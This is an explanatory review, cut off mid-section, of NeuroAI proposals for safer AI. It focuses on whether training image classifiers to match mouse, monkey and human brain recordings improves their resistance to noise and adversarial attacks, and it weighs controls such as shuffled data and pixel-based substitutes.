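# Using brain data and brain-like architectures to make AI safer: the NeuroAI proposals and their evidence

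## What do researchers want to take from the brain to make AI safer?

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build or understand AI, and AI to understand brains. Most of it has aimed to make machines perform better. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), for example, recommends it for the scope and efficiency of the algorithms it could produce. Since 2019, a smaller group of neuroscientists and AI researchers has wanted to use it to make AI safer. They hope to find out what makes human and animal brains dependable and build that into AI systems.

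The idea started from a fault in image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories such as "dog" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a classifier name the wrong object by altering a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called such images adversarial examples. In one test, they altered a batch of photographs until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise did much less harm than these tailored changes. A classifier still got half of a set of handwritten digits right when noise had made them barely readable, but tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different pictures, so the fault was not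 limited to one badly trained program. Attackers have since found similar faults in language models and in a Go program that plays better than any person.

### Networks, brains and representations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of a list of numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. In symbols, $h = f(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input list, $W$ a table of weights, $b$ a list of constants and $h$ the output, which becomes the next layer's input. For an image classifier, the first input is the image. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the list has 3,072 entries. The last layer produces one score per category. Training compares those scores with the correct label, computes a loss (a number that is large when the scores are wrong) and adjusts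 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A layer's representation of an image is the list of numbers it produces for that image. Neuroscientists also use the word for a brain area's pattern of activity in response to a stimulus. They observe these patterns through neural recordings. In animals, they can insert electrodes or use calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope. In people, they mostly rely on fMRI, which tracks blood flow and blends tens of thousands of neurons into each measured point, or EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

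Primates recognise objects using a pathway through the cortex that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A typical V1 neuron responds to a simple feature, such as an edge at a particular angle in one spot of the visual field. V4 neurons respond most to moderately complex shapes. A neuron in IT may respond to a face, and IT as a whole separates objects by category even when they move, turn or change size.

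To compare brains with neural networks, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed macaque monkeys 1,960 pictures of objects, each for a tenth of a second, and measured the firing at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 (*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*). Each picture thus produced a list of 168 numbers for IT, much like the output of a network layer. No site in the monkey corresponds to a particular unit in the network, so one common method compares responses to pairs of pictures. Researchers measure how similar the brain's responses to two pictures are, which is called their representational similarity. They then do the same for the network and check whether the two sets of similarities agree.

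Researchers could read an object's category as accurately from the responses of the best networks of the time as from those of monkey IT. One of these networks was AlexNet, the design that had labelled every altered picture an ostrich. A network can therefore come close to IT on ordinary pictures and still fail on altered ones, and anyone who hopes to make networks more robust by making them more brain-like has to address this.

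### How attacks and defences work

To measure the weakness, researchers let an attacker change an image within a fixed limit called the perturbation budget, written as ε. The limit usually applies to each colour value separately. Digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image this way at once. For ImageNet, a test set of larger photographs, the usual budget is 4/255.

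Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small changes can fool a network. A layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and tiny changes to them also add up if they all push the sum the same way. If a layer has 3,072 inputs that run from 0 to 1 and every weight has size 0.1, moving each input by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the sum shifts it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. Moving each input by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the sum by less than 0.2, because the changes mostly cancel. Tailored changes therefore do much more damage than noise.

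The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick for defences. It turns the training calculation around. Training asks how to change the weights so that the loss falls; the attacker keeps the weights fixed and asks how to change the pixels so that the loss rises:

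$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the operation $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget $S$ back to its edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point and repeats the step anywhere from seven to hundreds of times. The attack assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's weights.

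A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a conventionally trained network that scores 94.78% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack at the 8/255 budget.

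The best-established defence is adversarial training: attack the network while it trains, and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

in which the inner part finds the most damaging permitted change δ to each image and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. It paid for this on ordinary images, where it scored 87.3% against 95.2% for the same kind of network with normal training. Both figures have since improved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images, though across the 96 models for which he had a comparison the average loss against a conventionally trained network of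 similar design was still 7.6 points.

Many other defences only appeared to work, most often because they hid the gradient that attacks follow. If a defence rounds off the pixel values, for example, the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and misses adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly, for instance by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Randomness inside a network can also mask gradients, but an attacker can get around it by averaging over many runs. Real neurons are noisy, so a network that imitates them closely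 may look more robust than it is unless the tester does this averaging.

### From a mouse experiment to a roadmap

In 2019 a team trained image classifiers to recognize objects while also matching recordings from the visual cortex of mice, and reported that the classifiers handled noisy images better. The next year another group put a fixed model of monkey primary visual cortex (V1) at the front of standard classifiers. Later experiments used recordings from monkey V1 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), and then from people.

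The fullest statement of the programme is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of more than a hundred pages released in November 2024 by the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience and longevity research. Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli, Joanne Peng and eleven co-authors wrote it, including Andreas Tolias, who had also worked on the 2019 mouse experiment. The roadmap advocates large investments in the kind of research that Amaranth funds. It also acknowledges several weak points, including that the studies it surveys mostly compare brain-trained networks with undefended ones.

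The roadmap borrows its three safety aims from a framework that the AI company DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means a system keeps working properly when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Specification means it pursues what its designers intended, which may differ from what they wrote down. Assurance means people can understand, monitor and control it while it runs.

The first version evaluated seven proposals, and a revision in April 2025 brought the number to eight. Six of the eight fall into four groups based on what they would copy from the brain.

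| What researchers would copy | Proposals in the roadmap | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Train a model to reproduce recorded responses alongside its usual task |
| Architecture | Biophysically detailed models; better cognitive architectures | Simulate circuits from wiring maps and the physics of neurons, or build software around the mind's larger components |
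| A whole sensory system | Sensory digital twins; embodied digital twins | Train a model to predict how neurons respond to any stimulus, then study or reuse it; the embodied version adds a simulated body and surroundings |
| Values | Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from recordings and behaviour what brains learn to pursue, and train AI systems on that |

The groups overlap. The roadmap discusses the mouse experiment and the V1 front end together, under sensory systems, although the experiment copied activity and the front end copied architecture. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, a 2025 perspective article, later added to the architecture group by proposing that foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) be given the ability to act, a hierarchical structure built from reusable parts, and a memory for particular events.

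The revision added one proposal, an evolutionary curriculum, which would copy the process that produced brains by training AI agents in a series of environments modelled on animal evolution. The eighth proposal, using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems, copies nothing from the brain and is outside the scope here.

### The argument and what it depends on

The roadmap argues that people, the only known agents with general intelligence, can cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. It attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and the way it learns, so it proposes that AI researchers study both and copy what matters. It acknowledges that people also wage war and favour their own kind, and therefore recommends copying selectively. This requires knowing which features of the brain produce the good behaviour.

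For vision, researchers have a more specific argument for why copying might work. Many patterns in a set of photographs predict the right label, but some are faint textures that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Training on labels alone rewards a network for using any of these patterns. On this account, evolution tuned animal vision to the patterns that stay reliable in the world, so pushing a network toward an animal's responses should steer it away from the fragile ones.

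Salvatore and colleagues found some evidence that human-like perception and robustness are linked. They estimated the number of independent directions of variation among the images that a network confidently assigns to one category. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a category. When the images a network classifies as "cat" vary in almost every possible direction, a small change can turn almost any picture into one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer directions of variation were more robust. But the 10 to 20 figure, which stands in for human perception, comes from collections of photographs, and nobody measured the full range of images that people would accept as a cat.

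The link is weaker in the other direction, from robustness to human-like perception. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. The four classifiers predicted individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants did so about 86% of the time. Using images that split two classifiers pushes their average toward one half, so it is more informative that none of the four matched people noticeably better than the rest. Classifiers made robust by adversarial training evidently still fail to capture a good deal of human perception.

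The whole argument rests on claims that a reader could accept or reject one by one:

- Brains are robust in the sense that matters. Part of this is true by definition, since a change that fools people as well does not count as an adversarial example.
- The source of the robustness shows up in data that neuroscientists can collect. Most of the recordings so far capture responses to ordinary pictures, and few show what an attacked image does to a brain.
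- A network that copies those data becomes more robust because of what they contain. Extra training of almost any kind might have had the same effect.
- The gain adds something to adversarial training, which needs no brain data at all.
- Results from small image classifiers carry over to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and neuroscience can deliver them soon enough to be of use.
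- Human cooperativeness has a source in the brain that researchers can identify and write down, and an AI system with the same motives would be safe even though it might have far more power than any person who has ever held them.

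## What happens when a vision network is trained to match neural recordings?

To make a vision network represent pictures as a brain does, researchers can train it to do the usual task of naming the object in a photograph and also to match brain responses recorded while an animal or a person looked at photographs. This method is called neural-data regularization. A regularizer is an extra term in the training loss that favors some solutions over others; a common one penalizes large weights. The neural version penalizes a network when its pattern of responses to pictures differs from the brain's.

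Most later experiments followed the pattern of *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). The researchers chose mice, which have a simpler visual system than monkeys or people, because genetic tools let them record about 8,000 neurons at a time.

### From mouse cortex to a training penalty

The team showed mice 5,100 grey-scale photographs for half a second each and recorded from V1 with calcium imaging. The mice had their heads held still but could run on a treadmill. The team repeated 100 of the photographs ten times to measure how reliably each neuron responded, because a neuron that responds very differently to the same picture each time gives mostly noise. They then multiplied each neuron's responses by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is how much its average response varies from picture to picture divided by how much its response varies between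 showings of the same picture.

The mice saw the other 5,000 photographs only once, and single responses were too noisy to use. So the team trained a small three-layer network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the position and size of the mouse's pupil, and its running speed, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. The predictions contain no random variation, and the extra inputs help separate the effect of the picture from that of the animal's movements. To check the predictions, the team used the 100 repeated photographs and calculated how similar the cortex's responses were for each pair, averaging over the repeats. Similarities from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with these averages, and similarities from the predictions had a correlation of 0.73.

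The next step compares pictures with each other. Each photograph $i$ has a list $r_i$ of predicted responses, one per neuron. Subtracting the average list $\bar r$ and scaling the result to length one gives $e_i$, and the similarity of two photographs is

$$S_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j, \qquad e_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\lVert r_i - \bar r \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that two photographs produce the same pattern of activity, 0 means that the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. The 5,000 photographs form about 12.5 million pairs, and the team averaged each pair's value over eight recording sessions.

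The classifier was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, which had to learn the ten categories of CIFAR-10 in grey-scale. Li and colleagues computed the same kind of similarity from the outputs of five of its layers and let training decide how much each layer should count. Usually one early layer ended up with all the weight. For a pair of photographs $i$ and $j$, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}\right) - \operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\right)\right]^2$$

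$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the weight on the mismatch. The main experiments used α = 20. Arctanh magnifies differences near 1 and −1, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 becomes about 0.36 before squaring, while the gap between 0 and 0.05 stays at about 0.05.

Invented numbers for three photographs show the penalty at work:

| Pair | Mouse similarity | Network at first | Squared mismatch | Network later | Squared mismatch |
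|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.147 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| Cat and truck | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.202 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Dog and truck | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

For the cat and the dog, arctanh(0.30) is 0.310 and arctanh(0.60) is 0.693, so their squared difference is 0.147. The three mismatches average 0.116 at first, and multiplying by α gives a penalty of 2.3. If the classification loss is 0.5, the total loss is 2.8. Later the average mismatch is 0.010 and the penalty is 0.2. Even if the classification loss has risen to 0.6, the total is down to 0.8, so training favors this change although the network fits the labels slightly less well.

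In every training step, the network receives a batch of labelled CIFAR-10 pictures for the first term and a batch of unlabelled photograph pairs from the mouse experiment for the second. Both terms adjust the same weights. Training takes about twice as long as usual. This small network took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

### Gains against noise and distortion

Li and colleagues first tested the network on pictures with random noise added to the pixels. At the strongest noise level, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified about 20% of the pictures correctly and the mouse-regularized one about 50%, though the mouse-regularized network was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. A larger network, ResNet-34, improved in the same way on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. The gain grew steadily as the team raised α. When they skipped the predictor and took the similarities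 from the raw recordings, the network improved much less, so much of the gain depends on the denoising step. Training on a shuffled similarity table also helped somewhat, but less than the mouse data did.

The roadmap reports that this experiment improved accuracy by 22.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 points on CIFAR-100, both at a noise level of σ = 0.08. Li and colleagues plot accuracy against noise but state only the approximate 20% and 50% in the text, so the roadmap's figures were probably read from one point on the curves. These gains are for random noise, and protection against an attacker is much weaker.

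Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, instead gave the network a second task, predicting how strongly each recorded neuron would fire. Li and colleagues had considered this and decided against it, because the layer of weights added to predict the neurons can absorb much of the difference between network and brain and leave the network's own representation unlike the brain's. But the method is simpler, because the two tasks share the network's early layers and then branch. Safarani's team also learned the balance between the two losses during training, whereas Li's team had to choose α.

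The recordings came from 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, which saw about 24,000 photographs for 120 milliseconds each. As in the mouse experiment, the team trained a model on the recordings to predict the neurons' responses, then used it to generate responses to all 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories. The vision network was VGG-19, an older 19-layer design.

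The researchers tested the monkey-trained network on 14 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, none of them designed to fool it. Each came at five levels of severity. For each distortion, they divided the network's accuracy by that of an ordinary VGG-19, and the average ratio was 118%. At that ratio, if the ordinary network scored 20% under some distortion, the monkey-trained network would score 23.6%. It did better on nine of the 14 distortions and showed no benefit on the weather group. On undistorted pictures its accuracy fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

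The roadmap lists this experiment at +9.0% in a column of accuracy gains. That number seems to come from a variant that Safarani and colleagues trained on the real recordings without the predictor. Its score was 109% of the ordinary network's. If so, the +9.0% is a ratio and should not be listed with the percentage points in the rest of the column.

Safarani and colleagues tested whether a network can become robust to distorted pictures by learning from responses to clean ones, using another network in place of a monkey. They trained the early layers of the first network on distorted pictures, which made it robust, and converted its responses to clean pictures into simulated V1 activity. A second network, trained to reproduce that activity, was nearly as robust as the first to most distortions, although it had not been trained on distorted pictures. A network can therefore gain robustness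 from another system's responses to clean pictures, provided that the other system is robust and its responses are free of noise. Real recordings are noisy and cover a few hundred neurons, and the network trained on monkey recordings gained less robustness.

The team also examined how the monkey data had changed the network. They reconstructed pictures from the activity of the shared layer, limiting the total contrast so that the pictures would show only what the layer was most sensitive to. Reconstructions from the ordinary network kept more of the background noise, while those from the monkey-trained network had more of their contrast in the edges of objects and the regions that people tend to look at. The team describes this evidence as purely correlational.

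### Gains against an attacker

Li and colleagues also attacked their network. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label, measured by the most that any pixel changed. They used PGD with many step sizes and up to 200 steps, along with an attack that starts from a picture the network already puts in another category and works back toward the test picture along the border between the two categories. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the median change was 0.0025 for the ordinary network and 0.0034 for the mouse-regularized one, an improvement of a little over a third. On the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file, these changes are 0.6 and 0.9, both less than one step. Li and colleagues give a figure of 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, more than eight times the figure for theirs.

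In 2022 Joel Dapello and colleagues trained CORnet-S, a network whose stages correspond to areas of the primate visual pathway, to match IT, the last stage of that pathway, instead of V1. According to the roadmap, they used the responses of 188 macaque IT neurons to 2,880 grey-scale pictures. The penalty compared sets of similarities, much as Li's did. The roadmap reports gains of 20.9 percentage points under a PGD attack with ε = 0.001 on pictures of the same kind, and 11.1 points with ε = 0.002 on photographs from another collection. Under attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the gains were 13.3 and 9.6 points.

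These are the largest gains in adversarial robustness that the roadmap lists for networks trained on recordings, but the attack budgets are tiny. A budget of 0.001 is a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale and about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. An ordinary network already loses much of its accuracy at that level, which leaves room for a large gain, but a gain there does not show how the network would perform at the standard budget.

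Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, thought the earlier gains were modest because comparing similarities is a crude method. It forces a whole layer of the network to resemble the hundred or so neurons that an electrode array happens to reach, and those neurons respond to only part of the image. In its basic form, it also counts unreliable neurons as much as reliable ones, which Li's team had addressed by weighting.

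Their alternative builds on canonical correlation analysis. Given network activity $x$ and neural activity $y$ for the same pictures, this technique looks for weights $a$ and $b$ such that the two weighted sums $a^{\top}x$ and $b^{\top}y$ rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then looks for a second pair of weightings, independent of the first, and so on up to a chosen number, here ten. Units and neurons that have nothing in common with the other side receive little weight. In the "deep" version, $x$ and $y$ each pass through a small network first, which allows for more complicated relationships. The loss is

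$$L = \lambda L_{\text{DCCA}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{DCCA}}$ falls as the correlations rise, and λ = 0.5 worked best.

The neural data came from V1 in three anaesthetised macaques shown 956 images, a mix of photographs and striped patterns. Regularizing CORnet-Z, a small relative of CORnet-S, with these data raised its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for an earlier similarity-based regularizer. The regularized network also did better at low and moderate attack strength, but the advantage disappeared at high strength. Pirlot and colleagues tested only the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones, so a network can withstand it and still fail against a multi-step attack.

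Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, consider that method weak and prone to gradient masking. They used two kinds of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a wrong label. They also used EEG from people, which is much cheaper to collect than recordings from electrodes in monkeys. The EEG was recorded while ten people looked at 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. A ResNet-50 classifier learned to name the object and to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over 100 time points, or 1,700 values per photograph.

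Guo and colleagues built 24 variants that differed in how they predicted the EEG and in which layers fed the prediction. They trained each variant for every person from three random starting points, for a total of 720 networks. One of the strongest designs gained an average of 4.4 points under PGD attacks that limited the change to each pixel, though seven of the ten budgets in that average were at or below 0.001. The same design gained an average of 8.0 points under PGD attacks that limited the overall change and 7.6 points under Carlini–Wagner attacks. Many of the other designs gained between one and six points. Networks trained on shuffled EEG also gained some robustness. The phrase "limited but consistent" in the paper's title is a fair description of the overall results.

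*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the most systematic experiment with human data. It uses public fMRI recordings of people viewing thousands of everyday photographs. The main analysis covers only the person with the cleanest signal, who had seen 9,841 different photographs. For each of seven visual areas, from V1 to a region they call TO near the temporal lobe, the researchers trained a predictor of the brain response and then used it to guide the training of a separate ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories. The guided network has a second output layer, and the loss adds the squared distance between that layer's output and the predicted brain response.

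All seven guided networks resisted PGD better than the unguided one, and the gains grew roughly in the order of the visual pathway. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least and about equally, V4 helped more, the next three areas helped more than V4, and TO helped most. The order held under several other attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard set of different attacks that is harder to defeat by gradient masking. It also held on CIFAR-100, with smaller gains, and Shao and colleagues found a similar order in three other people. Shuffled guidance brought no such benefit in this experiment, unlike in the EEG study.

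The order fits the idea that representations grow more stable along the visual pathway, but TO's lead could also come from better data. TO had the cleanest fMRI signal of the areas and the most accurate predictor. It is best known for its role in seeing motion, which would not obviously help with recognising objects in photographs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the area or the quality of its data produced the difference.

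The team did rule out one simple explanation, that the guided networks were harder to attack only because their output changed more slowly as the picture changed. Ordinary regularizers can also produce this smoothness, so the team trained five networks with progressively stronger penalties on large weights and compared them with the guided ones at equal smoothness. The guided networks better resisted adversarial examples made for a different network. They also relied more on shape. Shown a picture with the outline of a llama and the texture of broccoli, they answered "llama" more often than the other networks did.

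### Does a closer match bring more robustness?

If resemblance to the brain produces the robustness, networks that match the recordings better should be more robust. Several teams found this. Among Safarani's networks trained on monkey recordings, those that predicted V1 better also resisted distortion better, even after allowing for differences in ordinary accuracy. Across Guo's 720 networks, how well a network predicted the EEG correlated with how well it resisted attacks, with a coefficient between 0.53 and 0.61. The correlation was strongest for the signal about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, and for electrodes over areas somewhat later in the visual pathway than V1.

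A follow-up to the fMRI work found that correlations like these can mislead. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated what the brain data had changed in the guided networks. One theory was that the networks had learned to use coarse structure in pictures and ignore the fragile fine texture. Another involved a band of medium-sized detail that people depend on to recognise objects. The team identified the scales each network used from the image changes that fooled it.

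The networks guided by later brain areas relied more on both coarse structure and the medium band. Reliance on the medium band had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The team then trained new networks to use these scales without any brain data, by scrambling all other detail in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Networks pushed toward the medium band became less robust than ordinary ones. Networks pushed toward coarse structure became slightly more robust, even though some shifted toward it up to four times as far as the guided networks had. The 0.98 correlation, measured across eleven networks, therefore did not identify the cause, and the much weaker correlations for the monkey and EEG data are no better evidence of a cause. The mouse experiment also has a rival explanation, since *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reports comparable robustness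 from a similarity table computed from a set of pictures, with no brain data.

Making networks more robust also fails to make them more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. These networks differed from ordinary networks but were no more similar to the monkeys. This agrees with Reznik's finding that robust classifiers still miss much of human perception.

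### How large the gains are, and on what networks

The experiments used different measures, so their gains cannot be compared directly. Each result below compares a network trained on brain data with the same kind of network trained without brain data or any other defence.

| Experiment | Brain data | Network and test pictures | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons at a time, 5,100 pictures | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random noise | Accuracy about 50%, up from 20%, at the strongest noise |
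| Li and colleagues | The same | The same | Attacker | Smallest successful change 0.0034, up from 0.0025 |
| Safarani and colleagues | Macaque V1, 458 neurons, 24,075 pictures | VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 14 distortions | 118% of the ordinary network's score |
| Dapello and colleagues | Macaque IT, 188 neurons, 2,880 pictures | CORnet-S, pictures like those the monkeys saw | Attacker, ε = 0.001 | +20.9 points |
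| Pirlot and colleagues | Macaque V1, roughly 100 neurons in each of ten sessions, 956 pictures | CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 | Attacker, single step | Better at low and moderate strength only |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG, 17 electrodes, 16,540 pictures | ResNet-50, photographs of 1,654 kinds of object | Attacker, mostly very small budgets | +4.4 points for one of the strongest designs |
| Shao and colleagues (2024) | Human fMRI, seven areas, 9,841 pictures | ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet categories | Attacker, range of budgets | Better for every area, most for TO |

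Training on neural recordings helps most clearly against random noise, because ordinary networks have plenty of room to improve there and the noise isn't designed to exploit their weak points. The gains against adversarial attacks are consistent across species and recording methods, so they are unlikely to all be accidents of one laboratory's set-up. But they mostly appear when the attacker is limited to much smaller image changes than in standard tests, and people still can't see the smallest changes that fool Li's network.

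All of these networks are small by current standards. ResNet-50, the largest ResNet here, has about 25 million weights. Some of Guo's designs include a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but use it only to predict the EEG and still classify the pictures with a ResNet. The 2026 work on spatial detail again uses ResNet-18 with 50 categories.

Pirlot and colleagues directly tested whether a stronger network also benefits from neural data. On CIFAR-100, their regularizer raised CORnet-Z's accuracy on clean images by almost five points. At the best setting, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and relying more heavily on the monkey data made the network worse. They suspect that ResNet-50 already forms fairly brain-like representations, which would leave less for the recordings to add. Because the test measured accuracy on clean images, it does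 not show whether gains in robustness would shrink in the same way.

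## Is it the brain data that produces the gain in robustness?

Training a network on neural recordings adds a term to its loss, often adds an output layer, and may add training pictures. Any of these changes could make the network more robust, so the gain alone does not show that the recordings matter. The three main explanations for the gain predict different results when researchers replace the recordings with something else.

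| Explanation | Why robustness would rise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra penalty helps | A second goal leaves the network less freedom to rely on fragile patterns | Meaningless targets work as well as real recordings |
| The data teach a preference for coarse features | Fine texture is easy for an attacker to alter, and the recordings steer the network away from it | Training that favours coarse features works as well, with no brain data |
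| The network learns something specific to brains | Cortex groups pictures in a way that ordinary training does not find | Only real recordings, matched to the right pictures, give the full gain |

### Scrambled recordings

The simplest test keeps the penalty but destroys the brain information in it. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues trained the small network CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100. During only the first 10 of 100 passes through the training pictures, the penalty pushed one early layer toward a similarity table from macaque V1 that covered 270 photographs.

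They then repeated the training with three substitute tables. For the first, they separately shuffled each neuron's responses across the photographs, so every neuron kept its usual range of firing rates but its responses no longer depended on the pictures. They filled the other two with random numbers, one with the same mean and spread as the recordings (0.495 and 0.582) and the other with the same spread but a mean of 5.

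Real recordings gave the highest accuracy, ahead of both sets of random numbers but only slightly ahead of shuffled recordings. The networks' mistakes followed a similar pattern. Close mistakes, such as "hamster" for a mouse, made up 22.8% of the ordinary network's errors. The share was 23.9% with either real or shuffled recordings, 23.7% with random numbers that had V1's mean, and 22.6% with the higher mean.

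Some arithmetic suggests why the mean matters. Federer's team did not subtract the average response before computing similarity, so two lists of independent random numbers with mean μ and spread σ have a similarity of about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

This is 0.42 with V1's values and 0.99 with a mean of 5. The V1 table therefore pushes the network to keep all pictures moderately distinct, while the other table pushes it to represent them all almost identically, which makes them hard to classify. A table can help without containing information about any picture, as long as it sets a useful overall spread. This fits Federer and colleagues' interpretation that the recordings teach the network how its responses should be distributed. But they measured accuracy and tolerance of mislabelled training pictures, and did not attack the networks.

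Pirlot and colleagues ran similar controls with their correlation-based regularizer and also tested the networks under attack. On clean pictures, the network trained on shuffled recordings scored within 0.4 points of the one trained on real recordings. Under attack, the network trained on real recordings was more robust, and at high attack strengths the shuffled version did worse than a network with no regularizer. Pirlot's team concluded that the brain's detailed responses to each picture contribute to robustness, beyond their overall statistics.

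That is the best evidence from the V1 experiments that the content of the recordings matters, but it is fairly weak because it rests on a single-step attack. In the same paper's supplementary tests, a network trained on random numbers unrelated to brain data was more robust than one trained on the real recordings once the attack was strong enough.

Shuffled controls from other teams gave mixed results. Shuffled data produced some robustness in Li's mouse experiment and Guo's EEG experiment, but none in Shao and colleagues' fMRI experiment, which fed the brain predictor a different photograph from the one the network was classifying. The fMRI control is probably weaker. If the mismatched photograph changes from step to step, the network has no link between picture and target to learn. The extra output layer can minimize its error by always producing the average brain response, and the rest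 of the network need not change. A shuffled table like Li's is arbitrary but stays the same throughout training, so the network can learn it and has to change its representations to do so.

Shao's team ran a better test of whether any extra penalty would improve robustness. They guided a network with an untrained predictor whose weights were random. The predictor's output depended on the picture in a fixed way, so the network had something to learn, and the network's representations did move away from those of ordinary networks. But it was no more robust to PGD attacks than an unguided network. So at least in this set-up, an extra penalty that changes the representations is not enough to improve robustness.

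They also checked that the gain was in the shared layers and not only in the classification output. They removed both output layers from each guided network, froze the rest, and trained a caption-writing module on top. When they attacked the captioning system, the networks ranked in the same order of robustness as before, with those guided by later visual areas the most robust.

Besides the shuffled table, Li and colleagues tried a target computed from VGG-19, an image classifier, using the layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1. This target is a useful comparison because it contains real information about the photographs but doesn't come from a brain. It improved accuracy on noisy pictures, but by less than the mouse data did. The comparison covers only one layer of one network, and Li's team reported the result only for random noise.

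### A similarity table computed from pixels

Elie Attias and two colleagues at Harvard found a better substitute for the mouse data. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, they examined what the mouse similarities in Li's experiment contained by computing the similarity of every pair of photographs from pixel values instead of neurons' responses. These pixel similarities correlated at 0.83 with the V1 similarities from the mouse predictor.

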